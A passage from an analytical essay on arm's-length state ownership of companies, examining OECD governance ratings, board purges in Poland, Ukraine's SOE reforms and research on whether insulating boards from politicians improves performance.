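All this reporting may still not satisfy someone who thinks that elected politicians should run public companies. The democratic objection to arm's-length ownership goes like this:

1. People who control public assets should answer to the public.
2. An elected government answers to the public because voters can remove it. They can't remove a board.
3. Arm's-length ownership moves control of public companies from the government to boards.
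4. Therefore, arm's-length ownership weakens democracy.

The OECD would find it hard to reject the first premise, because its annotation to Chapter I calls members of the public the ultimate owners of SOEs and says that those who exercise ownership should act as trustees of the public interest.

The second premise is only partly true. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely do so over one company, because the same vote also covers taxes, schools and other issues. The OECD, citing Milhaupt and Pargendler, adds that citizens disagree about what the government should aim for and, unlike shareholders, can't sell their stake. A board also answers to voters indirectly, through the government that appoints it, but if terms are staggered, a new government may need about two years to appoint a majority.

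The main reply to the third premise is that under arm's-length ownership, boards make the operating decisions, but the government still makes the political choices and has to publish them as objectives. If an energy minister keeps a loss-making plant open through private phone calls, voters don't know to blame him. If keeping it open requires a €30 million item in the budget, the opposition can campaign against it. Publishing which instructions the owner may give has a similar effect. On this view, voters gain control, because they can punish a government only for choices they can see.

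I find no fault with this reply as a comparison between published objectives and secret pressure.

It is weaker against a minister who gives open, written orders, which the laws of Australia and New Zealand allow, because voters can see those orders too.

The reply fails outright where governments don't publish their objectives. If a government shields a board without saying what the company is for, the board makes the political choices itself. Only 26 of the 49 jurisdictions in the 2024 survey had an ownership policy, and only nine said they regularly review and update it. Even a published policy may not be enough. Ukraine has adopted a new SOE law and an ownership policy, but OECD (2026) found persistent gaps in putting them into practice.

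Even good objectives leave some political choices to the board. Suppose the government tells the railway to serve remote towns within a fixed budget, and costs rise until the money covers only one of two lines. The board must then decide which town loses its trains. V.A.1 would have the railway explain how it handled the trade-off, but the town's residents still can't vote the directors out. The owner could set priorities in advance, though it can't foresee every such choice.

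The state is not supposed to keep rewriting a company's objectives, so a government that won office by promising cheaper fares might have to argue that its promise amounts to a fundamental change of mission. The Guidelines don't say whether an election counts as such a change.

The objection is therefore a good reason to publish objectives and start reporting on them before taking powers away from ministers. It is strongest for a company that mainly chooses between groups of citizens, because the board would still make those choices after the objectives were published. For such work, a government might do better with an ordinary public agency under a minister, one of the alternatives that governments should consider, under the annotation to I.A, before deciding to own a company.

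## How well countries follow the Guidelines

Most of the survey figures so far cover one rule at a time, so they don't show which countries come closest to the model as a whole. The OECD and the European Commission tried to find out in 2022–23 by rating 40 countries on ten board practices. The OECD published the results in its 2024 report on state ownership.

### Ten practices, four categories

For each practice, a country could get one of four ratings:

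- Category 1: it follows best practice in all economically significant companies that the central government owns.
- Category 2: it does so only in listed companies or in a selected group.
- Category 3: its practice differs from best practice in a material way.
- Category 4: the practice is missing.

A company counts as economically significant if national law classifies it as large. Countries without such a definition reported on the companies that make up two-thirds of the state's portfolio, or on the ten largest if the portfolio was very big.

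The table gives the OECD's average for each practice and the number of countries in each category. Some rows add up to less than 40 because the OECD did not rate every country on every practice. It rated only 22 on employee representation.

| Practice | OECD's average | Cat. 1 | Cat. 2 | Cat. 3 | Cat. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board structure | 1 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Board nominations | 2 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
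| Safeguards against conflicts of interest | 2 | 7 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Employee representation | 2 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialised board committees | 2 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Oversight of internal audit | 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Definition of objectives | 3 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Point of contact between state and board | 3 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Minimum number of independent directors | 3 | 3 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
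| Board evaluation | 3 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 10 |

The counts are more reliable than the averages. Treating the categories as numbers gives a mean of 2.2 for objectives and 2.1 for both the point of contact and employee representation. The OECD shows the first two as category 3 but employee representation as category 2, and doesn't explain the difference.

Countries did best on board structure, but this is also the easiest test to pass. The Guidelines accept both single boards and separate supervisory and management boards, so a country with ordinary company law probably already meets most of the requirements.

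The weak results matter more for arm's-length ownership. Fourteen of the 40 countries either don't define objectives or define them in a way that differs materially from best practice. Only Denmark, Finland and Greece reached category 1 for requiring a minimum number of independent directors.

Countries follow the Guidelines least well on board evaluation. No country reached category 1, and ten had no proper practice, including Germany, Denmark and South Korea. In the OECD's wider survey, 26 of 38 jurisdictions evaluated the board as a whole, but only 31% paid particular attention to the chair, and few required an improvement plan afterwards. The skills profile for new directors is supposed to start from the evaluation, so a poor evaluation also weakens the next round of nominations.

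A companion table covers twelve disclosure practices. In the OECD's averages, six fell in category 2 and six in category 3. Sweden and Norway were the only countries with no rating below category 2 in either table, although Norway has no rating for board evaluation.

### Who does well on nominations

The 15 countries in category 1 for nominations include Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and Poland. Another 13, among them France, Denmark, Israel and the United Kingdom, are in category 2. The 12 in category 3 include Australia, Brazil, Canada, Hungary and Ukraine. No country is in category 4, so all 40 have some kind of procedure.

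Israel's procedure for choosing directors is more elaborate than its rating suggests. According to an earlier OECD review, the agency that co-ordinates state ownership there set up a pool of candidates called the Directors Team. In the round launched in 2015, some 7,100 people applied. The agency scored the applications, interviewed about 1,000 people and put the best 500 in the pool. Ministers then chose directors from the pool, and a public committee headed by a retired judge had to approve them. Ministers could also nominate people outside the pool, who had to meet the same standard.

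Israeli ministers therefore still choose board members, but their choice is restricted. Brazil is in category 3 even though its ban on politicians goes further than the OECD's. The ban doesn't set out how to select board members, and a judge suspended part of it while the exercise was under way.

### What a rating is worth

The ratings are based largely on what governments reported about themselves. According to the OECD, its staff added desk research where necessary and changed some answers when they had evidence. The exercise was meant to capture actual practice as well as law, but the official who fills in the questionnaire can confidently copy out the law and may lack the data and the courage to report how often ministers get around it.

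The ratings also don't always fit the recorded answers. An annex to the OECD's 2024 report lists who speaks for the board in its dealings with the state. Five of the rated countries have the same entry, that board members represent the company collectively. Yet Poland and Ukraine are in category 2 on this practice, Bulgaria and Colombia in category 3, and Romania in category 4. Bulgaria is also in category 1 for the board's oversight of internal audit, although its internal auditors may report to the chief executive instead of to the board. The OECD may have updated some answers after settling the ratings, or known more than it recorded in the annex.

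Self-reporting can also make candid governments look worse than those that describe only their formal rules. Romania told the OECD that its boards have full discretion over executives in theory, but that in practice the state often appoints executives directly for an "interim" period of up to six months, which it can extend.

The exercise took place before the 2024 edition of the Guidelines, so part of its standard is out of date. Its benchmark for independence, based on the 2015 text, leaves out ties to the state. The United States, Japan, Mexico and Iceland are OECD members but did not take part in the data gathering. China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were in the wider survey but not in this exercise, so the ratings leave out several of the largest state owners.

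The biggest gap is that none of the ten practices covers the removal of directors or the appointment of the chief executive. A government could dismiss every board on its first day in office, appoint new directors through the recommended procedure, and keep its category 1 rating for nominations.

### Poland after two elections

Poland is in category 1 for nominations and reported strict rules to the OECD. Elected politicians, former politicians, political appointees in ministries and civil servants may not serve on the boards of state companies. Poland also reported that the state is not consulted about chief executives.

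The rest of that answer gives less assurance that appointments are independent of ministers. A Polish company has a supervisory board and a management board, which the chief executive leads. In some companies, the supervisory board appoints the managers after a qualification procedure. In others, the shareholders' meeting appoints them, and the supervisory board "may" run such a procedure. If the state owns every share, the shareholders' meeting is in effect a minister, who makes these appointments himself rather than being consulted on them.

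A law of December 2016 was supposed to move companies towards the first arrangement. It obliges whoever holds the state's shares to work towards company statutes under which the supervisory board hires managers through a recruitment procedure and can dismiss them. The law came during a purge that followed the Law and Justice party's election victory in October 2015. By the end of January 2018, there had been more than 2,500 changes on the management and supervisory boards of state companies. *State-owned enterprises*, a January 2026 analysis by the Polish news site XYZ, cites this figure from the newspaper Puls Biznesu.

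A new governing party could purge the chief executive of every state-owned company without breaking the law. As shareholder, the government has the right to replace each supervisory board. The new board can then dismiss the chief executive, advertise the post and assess the candidates.

Before the October 2023 election, Poland's opposition Civic Coalition promised to end political appointments by dismissing all members of supervisory and management boards and openly recruiting new ones on competence. It came to power and largely carried out the dismissals. XYZ examined nearly 30 major state companies and found that every chief executive from the previous government's time had gone, except at the airline LOT. LOT's supervisory board dismissed its chief executive in December 2024 but reinstated him three months later.

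Twelve more changes of chief executive followed, not counting acting chief executives. XYZ calculates that this is one change every two months, compared with one every 20 days during Law and Justice's first term, and calls it progress. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the two-month figure leaves out the new government's first wave of replacements, while the 20-day figure appears to include Law and Justice's. Adding the missing wave gives about 40 changes in the 25 months from December 2023 to January 2026, or one every 19 days. The two samples cover different companies, so turnover may still have fallen, but the figures don't show that it fell by two-thirds.

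The kind of person appointed does seem to have changed. XYZ found fewer openly political chief executives and more experienced managers, and leadership at the big banks and the oil company Orlen had been stable since the first wave of changes. One exception was the National Food Group, which a former Law and Justice minister ran until 2025, when a politician from the Polish People's Party, a partner in the new coalition, replaced him. Another was the state lottery, where journalists found local activists from the governing parties running regional branches, and the chief executive lost his job over it.

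At PKP Cargo, a rail freight company, a good selection procedure did little to protect the person selected. Agnieszka Wasilewska-Semail won an open competition and became chief executive at the start of 2025, but the supervisory board removed her at the end of December without disclosing its reasons. The energy news site WysokieNapiecie.pl reported that the chief executive of PGE, an energy company, was removed because of a conflict with the head of a subsidiary. XYZ wrote that the minister of state assets had orchestrated his removal.

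Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek, in *Zróżnicowanie składów zarządów i rad nadzorczych polskich spółek akcyjnych*, compared 6,489 Polish joint-stock companies between 2001 and 2017. Management boards lasted two years and three months on average, and those of state companies only a few days less. On this evidence, managers of Polish state companies don't lose their jobs much sooner than private ones. They may differ more in when they leave, with many going together after an election. An average over thousands of companies could also hide faster turnover in the few dozen that parties care about most. Totleben, Szarzec and Kardziejonek (2019), in *Rent-seeking by politicians in state-owned enterprises*, argue that Polish politicians use these changes of management to benefit themselves and their parties.

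The Civic Coalition had a serious defence for its mass dismissals, which was that if the previous government had filled the boards with its own people, respecting their tenure would have rewarded it for doing so. Emerging Europe's opinion piece *Poland's state-owned enterprises need genuine reform, not more politicking* describes the replacement of whole boards as a bold step towards depoliticisation, but warns of continuing political influence. The dismissals could have met the Guidelines' requirement of good cause if the government had assessed each director and dismissed the unqualified ones. But the coalition promised before the election to dismiss everyone, and that promise can't have been based on such an assessment.

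Poland's rating may well have described its rules fairly. The OECD assigned it before the 2023 election, but after the purge of 2015–18 had become public knowledge. Outsiders would also struggle to check Polish practice from official sources, since Poland is in category 4 for disclosing companies' objectives, disclosing pay and publishing an aggregate report.

### Ukraine's new law and its old owners

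Ukraine did badly in the ratings, with category 4 for objectives and category 3 for nominations. It then rewrote its rules during a war. OECD (2026), a review that the Ukrainian government requested, compares the result with each of the 2024 Guidelines, so it is a much better test of the gap between law and practice than the ratings are.

The SOE law of 2024 covers most of what the Guidelines recommend for boards. Supervisory boards must have a majority of independent members. The boards alone appoint and dismiss chief executives, and they approve the company's strategy and budget. The owner must send each company a letter of expectations every year. It can dismiss directors early only on defined grounds, backed by a structured evaluation. The ownership policy of November 2024 also bars the ownership entity from interfering in operational decisions.

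The state has more than 3,000 companies, however, and nearly 80 institutions exercise its rights as owner. The State Property Fund has 1,689 of the companies, the energy ministry 142, the justice ministry 126, and the National Academy of Sciences 94. Many ministries also make policy for or regulate the sectors where their companies operate. Some have set up separate ownership units, but the OECD found that these lacked formal firewalls or separate reporting lines. An official in such a unit may therefore answer to the same superior as the colleague who writes the sector's rules.

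The owners have been slow to produce the documents the model depends on. In August 2025, 38% of operating SOEs had no approved letter of expectations, 41% had no strategic development plan and 55% had no medium-term investment plan. The OECD suggests that the planning system may need adjusting, because the letters partly duplicate the financial plans. The government has classified its companies by the reason for owning them but hasn't published the list. Under the ownership policy, it doesn't have to publish its reasons for owning individual companies until three months after martial law ends.

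These figures can be read more generously. About a year and a half after the new law, during a full-scale invasion, 62% of operating companies had received letters of expectations. The State Property Fund of Ukraine also stresses that many of the reforms date from wartime. Some secrecy about energy and defence companies is also easy to justify while Russia is bombing them.

The war is a weaker excuse for the problems with boards. A government resolution lets owners appoint directors without a competition in all but 11 companies while martial law lasts. Appointments have been late even at the largest companies. The term of the railway's supervisory board ended on 28 December 2024, and the government did not finish selecting a new board until October 2025. The OECD also found that ministries often chose the state's representatives on boards for the administrative posts they held rather than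 for their qualifications.

New nomination rules of 31 December 2025 should help. The supervisory board now draws up a profile of the skills it needs, for the shareholder to approve, and the owner must propose at least two candidates for each seat reserved for the state. The committee that selects independent directors for the most important companies is still a weakness, because its four independent experts cannot vote on who is chosen and only its government members can.

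### Ukrenergo and Energoatom

Ukrenergo runs Ukraine's electricity grid. According to the OECD, the government put increasing pressure on its board in 2024, until executives and board members resigned. The board was one of the country's better ones, with properly working committees, and on paper it alone had power over the chief executive's job.

Ukrenergo's board has seven seats, four for independent directors and three for state representatives. In May 2025 the energy ministry, as sole shareholder, changed the company's charter to require five votes to appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The independent directors kept the majority that the law requires, but they now needed the vote of at least one state representative to make either decision.

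Such a rule gives the minister a veto over the choice of chief executive, because state representatives often vote on informal instructions. A deadlock also leaves an acting chief executive in charge, and the OECD regards interim management as particularly exposed to political influence. Still, the state owns the whole company, and it may seem reasonable that at least one of its representatives should accept the person who runs the grid in wartime. The rule also gives independent directors some power, because the state can't appoint anyone without the support of two of them.

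The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), one of Ukrenergo's main creditors, warned on 6 June that the change might breach its loan agreements, which could mean early repayment, and urged the government to repeal it. The ministry partly reversed the change that month. The board can now appoint a chief executive by simple majority, but only in a third round of voting, after two rounds under the five-vote rule have failed. If the vote is tied, the chair decides. A tie should be rare with seven directors present, so this clause matters mainly when seats are empty, as they often are in Ukraine.

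The OECD concluded that the compromise did not fully restore the board's authority. It also noted that the board could choose only from candidates who came through management channels. The ministry had meanwhile introduced a similar rule for choosing the head of the gas pipeline operator. Strategic decisions at Energoatom, which runs the nuclear power plants, and at the hydropower company came to require qualified majorities. The Guidelines don't mention voting thresholds, so the ministry could say it hadn't broken them.

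In late 2025, anti-corruption authorities began investigating alleged irregularities in Energoatom's procurement and payments. The government then ended the supervisory board's mandate early. The affair had exposed weaknesses in risk management, compliance and internal audit. The case for removing the board is that overseeing these controls is one of its main jobs, and keeping it would have made the government look passive.

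The first objection to the board's dismissal is that the owner had helped weaken it. Delays in appointing independent members, for which the owner was at least partly responsible, and disputes over contracts meant that the board did not consistently have the independent majority it was supposed to have. The government also dismissed the board before anyone had completed an independent evaluation, although the law makes early dismissal depend on one. Later wartime amendments let owners evaluate boards without outside consultants.

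The Ukrainian government should have finished evaluating Energoatom's board before dismissing it, though the directors may have deserved to go. The evaluation procedure is meant for cases where a minister is in a hurry and has a plausible reason to act. Instead, the government removed the whole board and then loosened the rules for evaluating the next one. In the Telenor affair, the Norwegian minister also acted informally and under pressure, but she removed only the chair.

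At the DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, the OECD analyst Talisia zur Hausen said that Ukraine should move from "reform design" to "implementation discipline". The OECD can only recommend this, but lenders can withhold money. With its letters, the EBRD got the ministry to revise Ukrenergo's charter within weeks. The new nomination rules met a condition set by the International Monetary Fund, four months late. Ukraine is following the Guidelines partly because it needs loans, so its example is little help in predicting whether a government that doesn't need loans would follow them.

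### Why the rules work better in some countries

Sweden has the most consistent ratings among countries with a full set of ratings. On board practices, it has five ratings in category 1 and five in category 2. On disclosure, it has ten in category 1, more than any other country. Its government is told about the choice of a chief executive but is not consulted.

Sweden's rules are not especially strict. It allows elected politicians, political appointees and civil servants on SOE boards, while Poland bans all three. Its definition of an independent director also falls short of the OECD's benchmark. The OECD notes that Finland and Ireland may also lack an explicit ban on politicians, but that such appointments are not typical there. The law is therefore not the main reason politicians are uncommon on Finnish boards.

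Sweden's ratings depend on self-reporting as much as Poland's do, and should be checked the same way, by counting the directors and chief executives who leave after a change of government. There is a little independent evidence from Norway, the other country that scores consistently. Telenor's chair is only one case, but he kept his post for two years after a change of government, while nearly all the chief executives of Polish state-owned companies were replaced within months.

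Central ownership may be part of the explanation. Sweden has a single central owner, while Ukraine's 80 or so owners can hardly all employ people who know how to recruit board members. Poland fits this explanation less well. The OECD classes its ownership as dispersed, but XYZ describes the minister of state assets as overseeing most state companies. Putting so many companies under one minister seems to have made it easier to replace their managers all at once.

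The kind of board each government inherits probably matters more. A party that takes office in a country with professional boards gains little by dismissing them, and doing so would give its rivals an excuse to do the same later. But if the boards are filled with its opponents' friends, the new government has much to lose by leaving them in place and little reason to expect that its opponents would return the favour. Countries with quite similar laws can therefore keep either professional or partisan boards for decades.

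Polish politics since 2023 fits this explanation. Poland 2050, a small party in the governing coalition, proposed a law to bar people tied to the governing parties from management boards. The first draft stalled in committee because the larger partners would not support it. In October 2025, the deputy minister of state assets objected that the proposal would strip the government of control over the companies. Under the proposal, the parties that had just won that control would be the first to give it up. Parliament might more easily pass a law that takes effect only after the next election, because no party could be sure when voting whether the ban would restrain it or its rivals.

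## Whether the model improves results

A government can follow every rule in the Guidelines without knowing whether its companies will run better as a result. It can't find out from the OECD's ratings, which compare countries' practices with the Guidelines and don't measure how the companies perform.

The case for the model combines three claims:

- Political influence makes SOEs perform worse.
- Rules like the OECD's reduce political influence.
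- Companies therefore perform better when governments follow the Guidelines.

Barring politicians from the boards of state-owned enterprises would not necessarily improve results. The rule might remove politicians who were doing no harm, while ministers keep interfering by telephone. It might also create new problems, such as a board that nobody watches closely.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. To show that political influence does harm, researchers have to compare companies that differ in political influence but are otherwise similar. To show that a rule reduces influence, they have to measure influence before and after the rule took effect, both in the companies it covers and in similar ones it doesn't. To show that the rule improves performance, they have to compare profits or service quality across the same groups.

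Comparisons of that kind are rare. The OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises* reports favourably on efforts to shield boards from political interference, but it relies on accounts of national practice, which can't show what would have happened without those efforts.

### The price of interference

The best-known theory of why insulation might or might not work is in Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994), which assumes that politicians want votes. Shleifer and Vishny cite evidence that American municipal agencies typically employed 20 to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. They argue that politicians knowingly tolerate such waste because the jobs win support.

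In their model, a politician bargains with a manager, who acts for the company's private shareholders. The politician wants the company to employ *L* people it doesn't need, at a wage of *w* each. These jobs are worth *B(L)* to him. He can offer the company public money at a net cost to the treasury of *T*, which costs him *C(T)* in political trouble. This is usually less than *T*, since the money isn't his. The company earns a profit of *π* before it hires anyone unnecessary, and a share *α* of that profit belongs to the manager and private investors. One side may also pay the other a bribe, *b*. The two payoffs are:

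Politician: *B(L)* − *C(T)* + *b*

Manager: *απ* + *T* − *wL* − *b*

If the politician and the manager can't agree, the outcome depends on who controls hiring. A politician in control can add workers until the private investors have nothing left. If the manager is in control, the company hires no unnecessary workers and gets no subsidy. But both can usually do better by agreeing to trade jobs for public money.

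Suppose a company earns €60 million and private investors own 45% of it, so their share is €27 million. Let the minister gain 9√*x* from an excess wage bill of *x* million and lose *T*²/24 from a net subsidy of *T* million. These curves are invented, but their shape is plausible, since each extra job is worth a little less to him and each extra euro of subsidy causes him a little more trouble. The two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, a standard rule in bargaining theory that Shleifer and Vishny also use.

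| Who controls hiring | Excess wages (€m) | Net cost to the treasury (€m) | Left for private investors (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| The manager, without a deal | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| The manager, after a deal | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Either of them, if bribery is easy | 20 | 12 | Depends on the bribe |

In the example, moving control from the minister to the manager cuts excess wages by three-quarters, saving €27 million, but doubles the subsidy, which costs the treasury another €9 million. The public gains unless a euro of subsidy does more than three times as much harm as a euro of unnecessary wages. The exact numbers depend on the curves, but Shleifer and Vishny prove that, as long as nobody pays bribes, control by managers leads to fewer unnecessary jobs and larger subsidies.

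If politicians and managers can bribe each other freely, they agree on the same number of jobs no matter who controls hiring. Control only affects who pays whom. Shleifer and Vishny consider limited bribery more realistic, partly because a briber can't go to court over a broken promise.

An insulated board is in roughly the same position as the manager in this model. A minister who used to give it orders now has to offer something in return, so interference should decrease but probably won't stop. A board that can refuse the minister's orders but depends on his quiet approval of cheap loans is still likely to bargain with him, so the rules on money matter as much as the rules on instructions. In the model without bribes, anything that makes subsidies more politically damaging reduces both the subsidies and the unnecessary jobs. Publishing the cost of each public service obligation, as the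 Guidelines recommend, could have this effect.

Personal favours are harder to stop. A minister who hints that a director could get a second term or a better post is offering something close to the bribe in the model, and it would then matter less who formally holds power.

*The Costs of Political Influence* (2016), a study of firms in developing countries, offers some evidence that politically influential firms get favourable industrial policies but lose some of their freedom to dismiss workers in exchange.

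Shleifer and Vishny also predict that governments will lose interest in owning companies they can't use for political benefit. They argue that French conservatives privatised state companies partly because an independent civil service kept them from benefiting much politically from state ownership. If so, insulating companies from politics could lead governments to sell them. The prediction has exceptions, since Norway has kept its majority stake in Telenor for years while leaving the company to its board.

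In the model, the extra jobs are pure waste because they only move votes from one politician to another. But a railway's remote line may be worth its cost to the people who use it. A government that pays an independent board to run the line does what the Guidelines recommend and also makes the deal in the third row of the table. The model provides no way to distinguish a worthwhile public service from patronage, so somebody outside the bargain, such as the legislature, has to judge.

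### Politicians on Italian boards

The most direct evidence on politicians as directors comes from Italy's local utilities. *Board Composition, Political Connections and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises* (Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni, 2012) examines 114 of them and finds that politically connected directors dominated their boards. These directors had a positive and statistically significant effect on employment and a negative one on performance, as Shleifer and Vishny's model would predict.

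The study supports the claim that political influence does harm, but the harm could have another cause. A city where parties hand out jobs as favours may put politicians on the utility's board and also overstaff the utility, and the overstaffing might continue even if the politicians left the board.

A later study, *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises* (Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to an experiment. An Italian law passed in 2011 required a minimum share of women on SOE boards, and another in 2012 banned some former local politicians from executive positions in SOEs. Neither law applied to companies in which public bodies held only a minority of the shares, so the study used these companies as a comparison group. It followed about 7,500 companies from 2008 to 2018 and measured how much more the SOEs changed than the comparison group.

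| Outcome | Change in SOEs relative to minority-owned companies |
|---|---|
| Former politicians on the board | Down 2.1 percentage points |
| Women on the board | Up 3.9 percentage points |
| Profitability | Up 1.1 percentage points |
| Labour productivity | No significant change |
| Quality of local services | Up where SOEs had a larger share of the sector |

The two groups of companies had followed similar trends before the reforms, which makes it more likely that the reforms caused the later differences. The gain in profitability is modest but useful, since the average SOE in the sample was making a loss of about 3% of its assets in 2011. (A note to the results describes profitability as whether a company made any profit at all. But the average is negative, so it must be the ratio of profit to assets that the main text describes.)

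Baltrunaite and colleagues studied services such as buses, waste collection and water, comparing parts of the market where SOEs employed many of the workers with parts where they employed few. Quality, measured by citizen surveys and more objective figures such as the share of water lost in leaks, rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation more where SOEs employed many of the workers.

This is good evidence that changing who sits on boards can improve results, but much weaker evidence that removing politicians does. The average SOE in the sample had about four directors, so a fall of 2.1 percentage points means roughly one fewer former politician for every 12 companies. The number of women rose by almost twice as much. The two reforms came so close together that the study can't separate their effects. It attributes most of the improvement in directors' ability to new directors without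 a political past, both men and women, but it also finds that the politicians who still joined boards were more able than before.

The ban had a small effect partly because it covered only people who had held political office in the previous two years, and only in nearby administrations. Some owners may also have avoided the quota for women by switching to a single director, since the quota didn't apply to companies with only one. The share of SOEs with one director rose from 23% to 38%, while the share among the other companies rose from 18% to 22%.

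Still, the study gives all three claims a little support. A rule reduced the number of politicians on boards, and results improved. The study doesn't show what the much broader set of rules in the Guidelines would achieve, and it can't detect a minister's influence over directors who never held office.

### Countries that do everything well

Most other research compares countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published two such studies by its staff.

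*Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019) examined mining, energy, transport and water companies in 88 countries. Private companies were more productive than SOEs on average, but the gap narrowed as corruption fell, and in the least corrupt countries SOEs did about as well. The study estimates that if a typical country in the most corrupt group reduced corruption to the level of the middle group, the average profitability of its SOEs would rise from 0.4% to 1.6%, and their staff costs would fall from 37.6% to 32.7% of revenue.

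By the same calculation, productivity would rise about tenfold, which is hard to attribute to cleaner government alone. The study controls for income per head, but less corrupt countries also tend to have better courts, schools and engineers. Its corruption index also measures perceptions of a whole country, so it is only a rough guide to how much politicians interfere in a particular company.

The claim that the Guidelines improve performance has a similar problem. A government with a capable civil service is more likely both to adopt the rules and to run good companies. Suppose that a capable civil service adds three percentage points to SOEs' returns and that the rules add nothing. If only the countries with such a civil service adopted the rules, their SOEs' returns would still be three points higher than other countries', and a careless reader would attribute the difference to the Guidelines.

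*Reassessing the Role of State-Owned Enterprises in Central, Eastern, and Southeastern Europe* (Richmond, Benedek and colleagues, 2019), the other IMF study, scored governments' policies towards SOEs against the OECD's Guidelines and other standards, then compared the scores with company results in about a dozen countries. Where policies scored better, more SOEs had higher revenue per employee than the typical private company in their sector. The link with staff costs was weaker and could easily be due to chance. Richmond and colleagues say they can't establish causation. They also warn that, because their index scores stated policies, some countries score better than their practice deserves.

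Politics may also affect results. *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study in which Ruth Aguilera found that SOEs had better financial results under right-leaning governments, and better still where the government faced few political constraints. If governments that want profitable SOEs also tend to favor corporate governance codes, the codes will look more effective than they are.

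Following the same companies over time removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. But it creates another problem, because governments often reform SOEs that are doing badly, and companies tend to recover somewhat from a very bad year with or without reform.

Baum and colleagues studied conditions that the IMF attached to its loans, such as independent audits or better monitoring of SOEs. Each governance condition was associated with an improvement in SOEs' return on equity about half a percentage point larger. They conclude that such reforms help, but they found no systematic difference between conditions that governments met and those they didn't.

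This result casts some doubt on the conclusion, because if governance reforms improved the companies, one would expect the reforms that governments carried out to do more than those they didn't. The study suggests that governments may have partly carried out the "unmet" reforms, or that the unmet reforms were more ambitious. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that something else in the loan programmes, such as higher electricity prices, raised profits, or that the companies were recovering from a crisis.

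Research within one country avoids some of these problems, but the results from Lithuania are mixed. Richmond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Curi, Gedvilas and Lozano-Vivas, which concluded that the country's governance reforms of 2012–13 made its commercial SOEs more efficient and that the quality of boards and strategic planning played important roles. *The paradox of independent board members and financial return of state-owned enterprises* (Voveris, Jaržemskis and Girdvainienė, 2024) looked only at the share of independent directors and concluded that appointing them doesn't by itself guarantee better returns. The reforms changed much more than the number of independent directors, so both findings could be right, and a government that only appoints independent directors shouldn't expect much improvement.

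### Success under close direction

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that SOEs can succeed, citing examples such as Singapore Airlines and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. He adds that the usual complaints about SOEs also apply to large private companies, whose many small shareholders struggle to control managers.

POSCO is a harder case for arm's-length ownership, because a purely hands-off owner would probably not have built it. South Korea's government founded the company in 1968 as a national project and backed it closely. It became one of the world's most competitive steelmakers before the state sold its last shares in 2000.

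But a list of successes can't show how often close direction works. Shleifer and Vishny's examples are failures. French politicians chose to build the supersonic airliner Concorde rather than a jet with a broader market, and the state bank Crédit Lyonnais lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist party. A fair test would cover every company that a government directed closely, including the forgotten ones. On average, SOEs do seem to lag behind private firms, at least in some regions. *State-Owned Enterprises in Emerging Europe* (Bower, 2017) found that they were less profitable and used resources less efficiently in most sectors in 11 countries, though the gap varied widely.

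Chang's examples show that insulation isn't necessary for success. They are also compatible with much of the OECD's advice, since the Guidelines call for an active owner and allow the state to set ambitious goals. The disagreement is about whether officials should also help carry out those goals.

The Polish railway group PKP, the parent of PKP Cargo, shows how unclear that distinction can become. According to a case study in Richmond and colleagues, the group employed more than 245,000 people in 1994 and about 70,000 in 2017. These figures overstate the job cuts because some of the jobs moved with subsidiaries that PKP sold. Several laws split the group into separate businesses and opened the tracks to competitors. In 2012 the government appointed new managers and told them to improve performance and revive delayed privatisations. Debt fell and productivity improved.

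The managers needed political support for these changes because dismissing tens of thousands of railway workers is politically damaging for any government. Richmond and colleagues describe a tension between managing companies at arm's length and supporting such hard choices. A government can reduce this tension by deciding openly on the break-up and the funding for redundancies, and letting the board decide which jobs to cut. If the state had simply not interfered, PKP would probably have remained overstaffed and in debt.

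The usual reply to people who favour close direction is Temasek, a holding company that Singapore set up in 1974 to own and manage its state companies. Temasek is the majority owner of Singapore Airlines. The finance minister holds all of Temasek's shares, but the government says that it doesn't direct the company's business decisions. Singapore's president must agree to the appointment or removal of any director or the chief executive. Chang can therefore cite the airline as proof that state ownership works, but supporters of the OECD's model can also cite Temasek as proof that it helps to insulate state companies from politics.

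It is less clear that insulation explains Temasek's success. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the country has not had the changes of government that tempt politicians in Poland to replace their predecessors' appointees. Singapore also has little corruption, and Baum and colleagues would expect its SOEs to do well for that reason alone. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician who feels secure in office gains little from handing out unnecessary jobs, so he may leave companies alone even without rules against interference.

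Temasek's separation from the government also depends partly on trust. Ho Ching, who ran the company from 2004 to 2021, is married to Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister for nearly all of that time. She held no political office, so a rule against appointing officeholders would not have excluded her. Few countries would regard such an appointment as arm's length, yet Temasek kept its reputation. Its record is good evidence that a state can own companies without ruining them, but it gives little reason to think that another state could get the same results by copying its structure.

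### What profit leaves out

Nearly all this research measures profit, productivity or employment. *State-Owned Enterprises in Developed Market Economies* (Del Bo, Florio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the past two decades, also lists profitability and productivity among its key measures. The Italian study is unusual in measuring service quality, but passenger satisfaction and fewer leaks don't show whether a company is safe.

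Profit can be a misleading measure of results. Postponing track repairs makes a railway more profitable at once, but any resulting accident may happen years after the researchers have stopped collecting data. These studies also don't measure restraint, such as whether a board turns down a profitable project because it is too dangerous, and that kind of decision would matter most in an AGI project.

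Shleifer and Vishny mention in a footnote that what a politician wants from a company could be socially useful, such as low pollution, which changes the meaning of their result. If the €36 million in the earlier example were safety spending that the minister insisted on, moving control to the manager would cut it to €9 million. The company would look better run, with higher profits and fewer staff. If the minister were instead pressing the company to open a nuclear plant before an election, an insulated board could protect the public by refusing.

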